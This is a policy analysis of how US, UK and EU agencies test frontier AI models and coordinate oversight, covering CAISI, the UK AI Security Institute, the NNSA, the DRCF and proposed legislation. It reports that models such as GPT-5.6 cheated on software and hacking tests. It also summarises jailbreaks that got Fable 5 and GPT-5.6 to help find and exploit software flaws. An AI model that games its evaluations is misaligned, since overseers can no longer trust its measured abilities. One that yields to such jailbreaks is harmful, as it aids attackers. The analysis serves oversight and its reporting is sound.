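Unlike an airliner's spare parts, agencies react to one another. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a political leader decides how many agencies should do a job, and each agency has its own preferences and chooses how hard to work. Several agencies can do worse than one, because each may leave the effort to the others. Extra agencies can help a leader whose aims differ from theirs, but they help less if even one agency wants roughly what the leader wants. A leader who can take the job away from an agency that disappoints may not need extra agencies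 at all.

On this reasoning, a second tester is more useful to Congress than to the president, because a president can move model testing from one agency to another by order, as Trump largely did in June 2026, while Congress has to pass a law. A Congress that cared mainly about safety might also distrust both existing testers, since Commerce exists to promote growth and the NSA's parent department wants to use the models itself.

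### Flaws that the British testers found

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long report on what the model can do and how they tested it. These cards are the main public source on what government testers find, although the developers decide what goes into them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 covers two versions of one model. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block help with hacking. To test them, Anthropic offered the public rewards for "jailbreaks", which are prompts or programs that get round a model's safeguards. It received about 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours of work. Only two succeeded, each on a single, fairly simple task. None of the 2,000 submissions to a private contest succeeded.

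Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, the testers could sometimes make the model take several malicious steps in a row, but could not reliably make it finish a long attack.

This comparison makes the Institute look better than it should, because the public contestants attacked an older model with similar filters, could not automate their attacks and had to complete whole tasks, which is harder than getting an answer to one question. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, also had some success with single questions, and it got the older model to exploit a flaw in Firefox. The Institute itself warned that the time it had needed did not show how strong Fable 5's filters were compared with other models'.

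The evidence on GPT-5.6 is stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, in every round of its hacking tests, often within hours. Some of them let the model complete long tasks such as developing an exploit. OpenAI had also run more than 700,000 chip-hours of automated searching and hired four private organisations to look for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expected to find similar ones if it kept looking. OpenAI does not list what the four organisations found, so it is hard to measure how much the Institute added.

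Two testers can also see the same behaviour differently. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, caught GPT-5.6 cheating on software tasks so often that it did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. The Institute found attempted cheating in 12% of its hacking tests, slightly less than the 15% for the previous model. Anyone who read only the Institute's result might have thought the problem was shrinking.

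Transformer noticed that the cards for both companies' models credit several flaws to the Institute and none to CAISI. But neither card has a section on tests by CAISI, so they don't show that CAISI looked for these flaws and failed to find them. They therefore don't establish Transformer's claim that the British testers routinely find what other government agencies overlook. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April, had separate sections on CAISI's tests for biology and hacking. The GPT-5.6 card, from July, didn't mention CAISI. Officials had reportedly told CAISI a month earlier to stop publishing reports, which may be the reason, though neither OpenAI nor the government has confirmed it.

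The Institute is also part of another government. Its findings are good evidence that a second government can catch what an American developer and its contractors missed, but not that two agencies in Washington, or two in London, catch each other's mistakes.

A second government can also lose access more easily than a domestic agency. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on September 1 without letting the Institute test it first, although similar American organisations had access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after an incident during the Institute's work. But the Institute had been able to test Mythos 5, which was also restricted. With Mythos 5.1,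 it had no chance to catch anything the American testers might have missed before the release.

### What CAISI tested in June

The most promising case within one government is CAISI's work on Fable 5 while the Commerce Department's export controls were in force.

A company found the original problem. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a report in which Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

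Anthropic disputes that. It found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. It still worked with the government to train a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

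By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", apparently including the old ones. If so, CAISI rated the old safeguards more highly than did its parent department, Commerce, which had restricted the model partly because of their weaknesses. CAISI would then have caught an overreaction by Commerce, which is an often forgotten benefit of a second opinion.

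That reading depends on a single sentence from Anthropic, whose model CAISI was judging. For the British tests of the same model, Anthropic quoted the Institute's findings directly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that officials had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

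CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the controls began, but there is no public record of whether it noticed the weakness that Amazon reported. If CAISI missed it, the useful second tester was Amazon, which had a commercial interest in Anthropic. If CAISI found it and thought it minor, Commerce either did not hear that view or did not accept it. The government could settle this by publishing the dates and conclusions of the two tests, without revealing how to defeat the filters.

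### The nuclear agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons, began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), its experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

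The NNSA probably found things that nobody else could have. Anthropic explained that nuclear weapons information is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty judging the risk alone, and few civilian testers could do better. But this makes the NNSA the first tester of nuclear risk rather than the second. There seems to be no public record of another agency repeating its tests, so a flaw the NNSA missed might have stayed hidden.

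The NNSA then helped Anthropic build a safeguard program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in early tests. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs, Anthropic based the program on the list and tried it on more than 300 invented prompts, and the NNSA checked whether the program had judged them correctly.

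This is a sensible way to move secret expertise into a commercial product, but it is a weak check. If the list left out a warning sign, the program would probably miss it and the NNSA might not notice, because the same experts wrote the list and marked the answers. The Energy Department is also a customer, since Anthropic has supplied Claude to Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's weapons laboratories. A second agency with the necessary clearances, such as the NSA, would have a better chance of finding errors if it wrote its own prompts without seeing the list.

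### The Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre

Britain's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre work together but have different evidence. The Institute measures what models can do in a laboratory, and the Centre receives reports of real attacks. If the Institute judged a model too weak to break into a company's network, the Centre could catch the mistake by seeing criminals use the model to do so. The Institute could likewise warn about an ability that no attacker had yet used.

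There seems to be no public case of Britain's AI Security Institute or its National Cyber Security Centre catching what the other missed. The two are also not very independent. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the Centre's parent agency, became the Institute's interim director in September 2025. Close contact makes each more likely to learn what the other knows, but also makes them more likely to share assumptions about which attacks matter. For example, the Institute tests models on artificial networks called cyber ranges, which it acknowledges have no human defenders. The Centre's specialists would be well placed to judge how much this distorts the results, but if they helped design the ranges, they would be checking their own choices.

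### Shared access and secret results

CAISI and the Institute have agreed to share research and model testing, and both have depended on the same companies for access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes what the company gave government testers, including unprotected versions of its models, details of how its safeguards work, a record of known weaknesses and the scores its filters produced. OpenAI gave the Institute the exact wording of its policies for GPT-5.6 and live results from its filters. In June Anthropic also promised the US government computing power for the official testers' research and staff to work beside them.

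Such help lets each tester aim at likely weak points instead of searching blindly, but it also makes the testers more alike. Two testers who start from the same list of known weaknesses may neglect the same unlisted ones, and both may accept the company's idea of what counts as dangerous.

The earlier sums can be used to compare these effects. Suppose a company briefs both testers, and half of their remaining misses are then in common. The briefing must cut each tester's misses from 30% to about 16% for the pair to do as well as two independent testers without a briefing. A government with two testers might therefore do best to let a company brief one fully while the other starts with only the model. The real rates are unknown, but a government could estimate them by planting flaws in a model and counting how many each tester found.

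Secrecy can make a second test more valuable, because testers who can't see each other's methods can't copy each other's mistakes. The NSA also knows things about attackers that civilian testers don't, so it probably misses different flaws than they do.

But Landau's argument about detecting errors holds only if somebody compares the results. The NSA, Treasury and CISA benchmark is classified, the Commerce Department's testing centre no longer publishes its findings, and it isn't publicly known whether any official sees both. If two tests disagree and nobody notices, the government pays for both and learns no more than it would from one. A tester whose misses never come to light also has less reason to work hard, and two testers can then be worse than one. Officials could publish how often the tests disagreed without revealing any methods, which would give Congress some evidence of whether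 the second test was worth its cost.

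## Which ways of coordinating agencies worked?

A second test of a model is useful only if someone compares it with the first, and agencies rarely do that without a standing arrangement. Governments have tried forums of regulators, taskforces, a White House coordinator, boards of national authorities and lead agencies. A good arrangement should reach decisions while they still matter, give a company one answer, and keep working when the people in charge change. Its members should share evidence and access to models.

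### Britain's forum of regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which began in 2020, has four members: the Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO, Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority. It has a chief executive and a small staff, but it cannot overrule a member.

Much of the DRCF's work consists of shared research and joint positions. In a paper on AI agents, all four regulators agreed that existing British law already applies to these systems, according to the law firm Ashurst's page *DRCF*, so a company can't expect an exemption just because its product is new. But the shared position doesn't settle how the four sets of rules fit together when, for example, an agent uses somebody's personal data to buy them a financial product.

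DRCF's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) also lists a joint statement by the ICO and Ofcom on online safety and data protection. The statement describes how the two regulators would identify companies of interest to both and share information about those companies. X became an obvious candidate in January 2026 because of Grok, but neither regulator has said whether they used this process for X.

The forum's best-documented experiment was the AI and Digital Hub, a one-year trial that began in April 2024. A company with a new product could ask a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators and receive free advice. A lead regulator drafted each reply, the others involved added their parts, and all of them had to approve the text. The forum published some of the answers as anonymous case studies.

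DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025) reports that the Hub received 30 applications, answered nine in full and partly helped eleven more. The other ten did not qualify or went no further. The target was to answer within eight weeks (56 days), but the accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days. The trial cost £1.27 million including preparation, or about £63,000 for each company it helped.

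The delays came largely from the design. Each regulator had its own procedure for approving advice and its own view of how much legal risk to take, and some were still writing the policies that the companies asked about. Many applicants also needed help framing their questions, since most were small firms that did not know the rules well enough to see where two regulators might disagree. Directors from the four regulators met as a board every fortnight to settle problems, which probably prevented worse delays.

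The forum hired a consultancy, the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services, to evaluate the Hub. Companies told the evaluators that they understood their obligations better and had saved time and money, and one made Britain a priority market after getting the Hub's advice. Some companies had expected much faster answers. The evaluators recommended continuing the service on a slightly larger scale, separating simple questions from complex ones and allowing more flexibility on the eight-week limit.

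This evidence is encouraging but limited. The companies were describing a free service, there was no comparison with firms that had asked each regulator separately, and the published account is the forum's own summary. Separating the simple questions might make the service faster, but relaxing the limit would only make the delays look better. The advice was informal and did not bind the regulators, so a company that followed it still risked an investigation. The forum acknowledged that its answers were not yet fully cohesive.

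In October 2025 the DRCF launched its next service, a Thematic Innovation Hub, beginning with AI agents (DRCF, 2026). The hub focuses on subjects more than on individual companies. This should reach more firms at lower cost, but a firm with an unusual product may still need a specific answer from two regulators.

The forum has done best at surviving changes of people. It outlasted the change of government in 2024, and in April 2026 it published its sixth annual workplan, which includes research into how consumers see the risks of AI and a review of the rules for managing them (DRCF, 2026). Its members are independent regulators with their own laws and budgets, so no minister can easily dissolve it as Burnham dissolved the science department. But the forum covers only four of the 13 or more British regulators with some responsibility for AI. The medicines regulator and the Equality and Human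 Rights Commission are not members.

### A taskforce without published results

The US taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) brought together people who test models and people who understand weapons and attacks. The US AI Safety Institute announced it on November 20, 2024, and chaired it. The announcement named the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health as its participants. The Energy Department brought ten national laboratories, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024).

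The taskforce's members were to develop tests and benchmarks, assess risks together and run joint exercises in attacking models, on subjects from nuclear security to conventional weapons. The idea is sound because no member has both access to the companies' models and all the secret knowledge a good test needs. A taskforce that combined the two could test for biological risks without waiting for the president to name a lead agency.

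NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, updated in May 2026, reports that the taskforce's participants now come from more than ten agencies but lists no benchmark, assessment or exercise. There seems to be no public record of one elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the taskforce produced nothing, since its members may have kept their results secret.

The government's behaviour in June 2026 is better evidence. When the White House wanted a benchmark for hacking, Executive Order 14409 gave the job to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA rather than the taskforce, which had existed for eighteen months and had benchmarks among its tasks. NIST, whose staff chaired the taskforce, got only a consulting role. The NSA and CISA were founding participants in the taskforce and may have carried over what they had learned, but it had not become the place where the government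 settled such questions.

The order did not make responsibilities clear to outsiders either. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, lists six bodies as jointly responsible for establishing the benchmark, but only three of them have that task.

TRAINS survived a change of president, the renaming of the centre that chairs it and several changes of director. A group of specialists who need one another's knowledge can carry on with little attention from senior officials, but that lack of attention can also leave it with little influence over their decisions.

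### The National Cyber Director

The White House coordinator for cybersecurity was meant to have that influence. As Frazier recounts, George W. Bush gave the job to a single White House official, Barack Obama kept the arrangement, and the first Trump administration eliminated the post in 2018. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress had set up to recommend a cyber strategy, proposed establishing a coordinator by law. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021. A president now needs Congress to abolish the office but can still ignore it.

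The law gives the director duties, such as coordinating national cyber strategy, but few powers that the president does not already hold. Congress usually avoids telling presidents how to use their advisers. The director can convene agencies and recommend a policy, but cannot order agencies to follow it or control their cybersecurity spending. Frazier cites John Costello and Mark Montgomery, who predicted when the office was new that its influence would depend on the director's closeness to the president.

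Events in 2026 bore them out. The Treasury secretary, who had no statutory duty to coordinate cyber policy, had more influence on the response to Mythos than the director, Sean Cairncross. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that six months earlier Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI. Three of the centre's officials would now report to the two men, a change a White House official blamed on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This was probably the informal arrangement that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described in November without naming the office.

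Within six weeks, Cairncross was leaving. Trump intends to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as the next director (Sabin, 2026, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*). Jay Clayton is acting director until the Senate confirms a successor, while also serving as director of national intelligence and leading the Super Intelligence Force. Having one person in all three coordinating jobs could speed up decisions, but only until Clayton gives one of them up.

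It also doesn't ensure that the right agencies take part. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from Clayton's task force, and it was still missing a month later. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said CISA's absence could hamper the group's work with the companies CISA knows best, those that run power, water and other essential services.

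The cyber director's office has not helped outsiders understand the government's decisions either. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office told the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project in a letter that it would not hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework, even though the two sides had reached an agreement in September after a lawsuit.

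Frazier suggests modelling a stronger cyber director's office on the US Trade Representative. The State Department led trade negotiations until Congress, worried that diplomacy was distorting them, created a special representative in 1962. By the end of the 1970s the representative had "primary responsibility" for trade policy by law, and was the president's principal adviser on trade and chief negotiator. Frazier would give the cyber director primary responsibility for cyber strategy and have the director lead the response to new risks. He would also let the office check that agencies' rules do not contradict one another, and give it more power to act on the strategy.

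That would have strengthened Cairncross's formal position against the Treasury. But the comparison with trade is imperfect, because a trade negotiation ends in one text that somebody must sign for the United States, which gives other departments a strong reason to go through the negotiator. In much of cyber policy, agencies act separately under their own laws, and Commerce could still have restricted Anthropic's models without the director's approval. And no wording can make a president take a particular adviser's calls. The proposal is better at preventing contradictory rules, because a legal power to review them would matter even if the director had little personal influence.

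### Europe's boards

In the EU, national governments coordinate through the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The EU AI Office attends without a vote and provides the Board's staff. The Board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the AI Act consistently. It first met officially in September 2024. In August 2025, a day before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, it joined the Commission in finding that a voluntary code of practice was an adequate way for developers to show they were complying.

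The Board's decision on the code was useful and timely, and it spared developers 27 separate opinions. The Board is less useful in disputes over a particular product, because it can only discuss the case. Late appointments also weakened it, because a representative could agree to a common approach in Brussels while the home country had no authority to apply it. Several countries were still in that position in June 2026.

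Data protection authorities had faced a similar problem with ChatGPT before OpenAI's move to Ireland gave the Irish authority the lead. In April 2023, two weeks after Italy's temporary ban, the European Data Protection Board set up a taskforce for the authorities to exchange information. They drew up a common questionnaire for OpenAI, so each authority did not have to write its own and the answers were easier to compare.

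The taskforce published its report in May 2024, thirteen months after it began. The authorities took the preliminary view that OpenAI could not excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance was technically impossible. They also thought that warning users about ChatGPT's mistakes was not enough to meet the law's requirement that personal data be accurate. The authorities shared these positions, but the report left the final decisions to the national authorities.

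The taskforce was therefore better at sharing evidence than at reaching decisions. In February 2025, after the same problem arose with DeepSeek, the Board widened the taskforce's remit from ChatGPT to enforcing data protection law on AI generally.

### A law for the testing centre

The Commerce Department's testing centre exists because successive administrations chose to keep it. In 2026 members of Congress proposed several ways to put it into law.

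| Proposal | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act, Senate | Put CAISI into law | Introduced in February 2026; a 2024 version passed its committee but not Congress |
| Great American AI Act, House | Put CAISI into law with up to $100 million a year, move it out of NIST and override many state laws | Draft of June 2026, parts of which its sponsors pursued separately |
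| AI Security and Innovation Act, House | Put the centre into law inside NIST with up to $20 million a year, and study moving it | Passed committee unanimously in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, House | Create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license auditors | Introduced in July 2026; in committee in September |

MeriTalk reports that two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate bill. The House draft came out two days after Trump's June order, according to FedScoop, but most Democrats thought its override of state laws went too far. Neither chamber appears to have passed any of these proposals by early December. Bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

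The AI Security and Innovation Act advanced most easily because it changes the least. The version published by the House Science Committee (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce sixty days after it becomes law to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because it was too early to know the right figure. Transformer adds that a House rule on spending had set the ceiling at $20 million. The bill would only authorize that sum, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law each year.

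The FRONTIER Act goes much further. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with two more members from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Developers would have to report serious incidents to the new Under Secretary, including a loss of control or a model that deceived its developer to get round its controls. The Under Secretary would have 180 days for each of three sets of rules, covering what developers' safety plans must contain, how private auditors get a licence, and when a changed model needs fresh attention, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. Giving one named official a duty to receive the reports would close part of the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed.

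But the bill gives few details about that official's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the post's many duties and points out that a single line in the definitions establishes it. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so a secretary who disliked the first round of rules could presumably choose a more compliant successor. The bill also doesn't specify how the new official would work with the NSA, which would keep its own role under the June order.

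Supporters of a statute argue that it would protect the centre from a hostile president and help it recruit, since good researchers hesitate to join an office that might disappear. A statute could also require the centre to publish its findings, which would have made the June 2026 instruction to stop much harder to give.

There are good arguments against a narrow statute. CISA and the cyber director's office both have one, yet both shrank in Trump's second term. Sabin reports that CISA is now recruiting again, with about 400 candidates in process and at least 600 more posts planned. A statute guarantees that an office exists, but its strength still depends on budgets and the president's interest. Congress might also write the wrong details into law. The Science Committee's bill limits how many technical experts the centre can hire, and Obernolte tried to remove the limit before withdrawing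 that amendment too. Neither the bill nor the money would require a developer to submit a model or another agency to take account of the results.

Moving the centre out of Commerce might only replace one problem with another. The Energy Department has supercomputers but might concentrate on weapons, and the Department of War is a customer for the models. The committee's compromise, a study, is sensible as long as nobody uses it as a reason to wait.

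Senators have also asked for better coordination without choosing a new agency to run the centre. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles for AI regulation that include federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Six days later she and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to the administration asking for enough money and experts for the centre, more testing at the national laboratories, and qualified private testers alongside the laboratories. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* summarises the letter. They sent it to Clayton and Kratsios, not the Commerce Secretary, although the centre belongs to the Commerce Department.

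### Forty years of shared biotechnology rules

In 1986 the White House science office published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight of the new technology among existing agencies under existing laws. The Agriculture Department would deal with genetically engineered plants that might harm crops, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) with pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with food and medicines. If a product concerned more than one agency, a lead agency would coordinate the review.

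A maize plant that makes its own insecticide can concern all three agencies because it grows in a field, contains a pesticide and may end up as food. The framework has generally let companies get such crops to market, and it has lasted through seven presidents and two major updates, in 1992 and 2017. Its stability shows that agencies can share oversight of a technology for decades.

The agencies were weaker at watching products after approval. In the 1990s the EPA approved a maize called StarLink for animal feed but not for people, for fear that it might cause allergies. In 2000 campaigners had taco shells tested and found StarLink in them, and companies recalled hundreds of products. Neither the EPA, which had set the restriction, nor the FDA, which policed the food supply, had found the maize in food.

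Auditors found related weaknesses in monitoring and information sharing. In 2005 the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that the department lacked basic information about the field trials it was supposed to monitor, including where some of them were. In 2008 GAO reviewed the framework and counted six known unauthorised releases of engineered crops into food, feed or the environment, though it found no evidence that they had harmed anyone's health. It concluded that the three agencies routinely coordinated but had no joint programme for monitoring crops already on the market. The Agriculture Department and the FDA also lacked a formal way to share information about crops still in trials.

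Some products did not fit the original division of responsibility, and one company had to deal with two agencies in succession as a result. The FDA spent years reviewing the company's genetically modified mosquito under animal drug law. In 2017, it transferred responsibility for mosquitoes meant to shrink wild populations to the EPA, which approved a field trial in 2020.

The parallel with AI is close in that Britain and India also rely mainly on existing regulators. The American agencies' trouble with StarLink suggests looking for failures after release, when each agency has finished its own part. But the parallel is weaker after approval, because a crop stays roughly the same while a developer can change a model every few weeks.

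### Groups of equals and lead agencies

| Arrangement | Decisions in time? | One answer for companies? | Shared evidence and access? | Survived new people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum | Late | Joint advice that bound nobody | Not known in the Grok case | Yes |
| TRAINS | No published results | Outside its job | Its main purpose; results unknown | Yes |
| National Cyber Director | Others made the main ones | No power to give one | Little sign of it | The office did; its influence did not |
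| EU AI Board | Yes, on the code of practice | Only on general questions | National authorities exchange views | Yes, so far |
| ChatGPT taskforce | Report after 13 months | Preliminary views | Common questionnaire | Yes |
| Biotechnology framework | Mixed | Usually | Weak after approval | Yes, for 40 years |
| EU AI Office, as lead agency for models | First questions after three weeks | Yes, on models | Can demand both from developers | Too early to say |
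| India's AI Governance and Economic Group | None known | No | No public record | Too early to say |

The groups of equal members lasted but made decisions slowly. Each member kept its own powers, so it had no reason to leave and usually no reason to compromise. By contrast, the EU AI Office could question more than 30 companies about their models without first asking 27 governments to agree. India's group has a powerful chair but no authority over the regulators outside it, so it resembles the American cyber director more than the EU AI Office.

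A lead agency can be slow or mistaken, and giving one agency every role makes its errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside research centres check the NSA's work. Its plan borrows from FedRAMP, under which independent assessors check cloud services before the government approves them. An extra assessor would take time, but the centres already have secure buildings and contracts with the Department of War. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner after consulting the NSA and CISA.

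Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a lead agency drafts a decision and the other agencies have four weeks to object. Their objections raised WhatsApp's fine in 2021, but the Irish lead agency had begun investigating in 2018, and the four-week limit applied only to the objectors. The EU has since adopted a regulation that, starting in 2027, will generally give the lead agency fifteen months to produce its draft in such cases.
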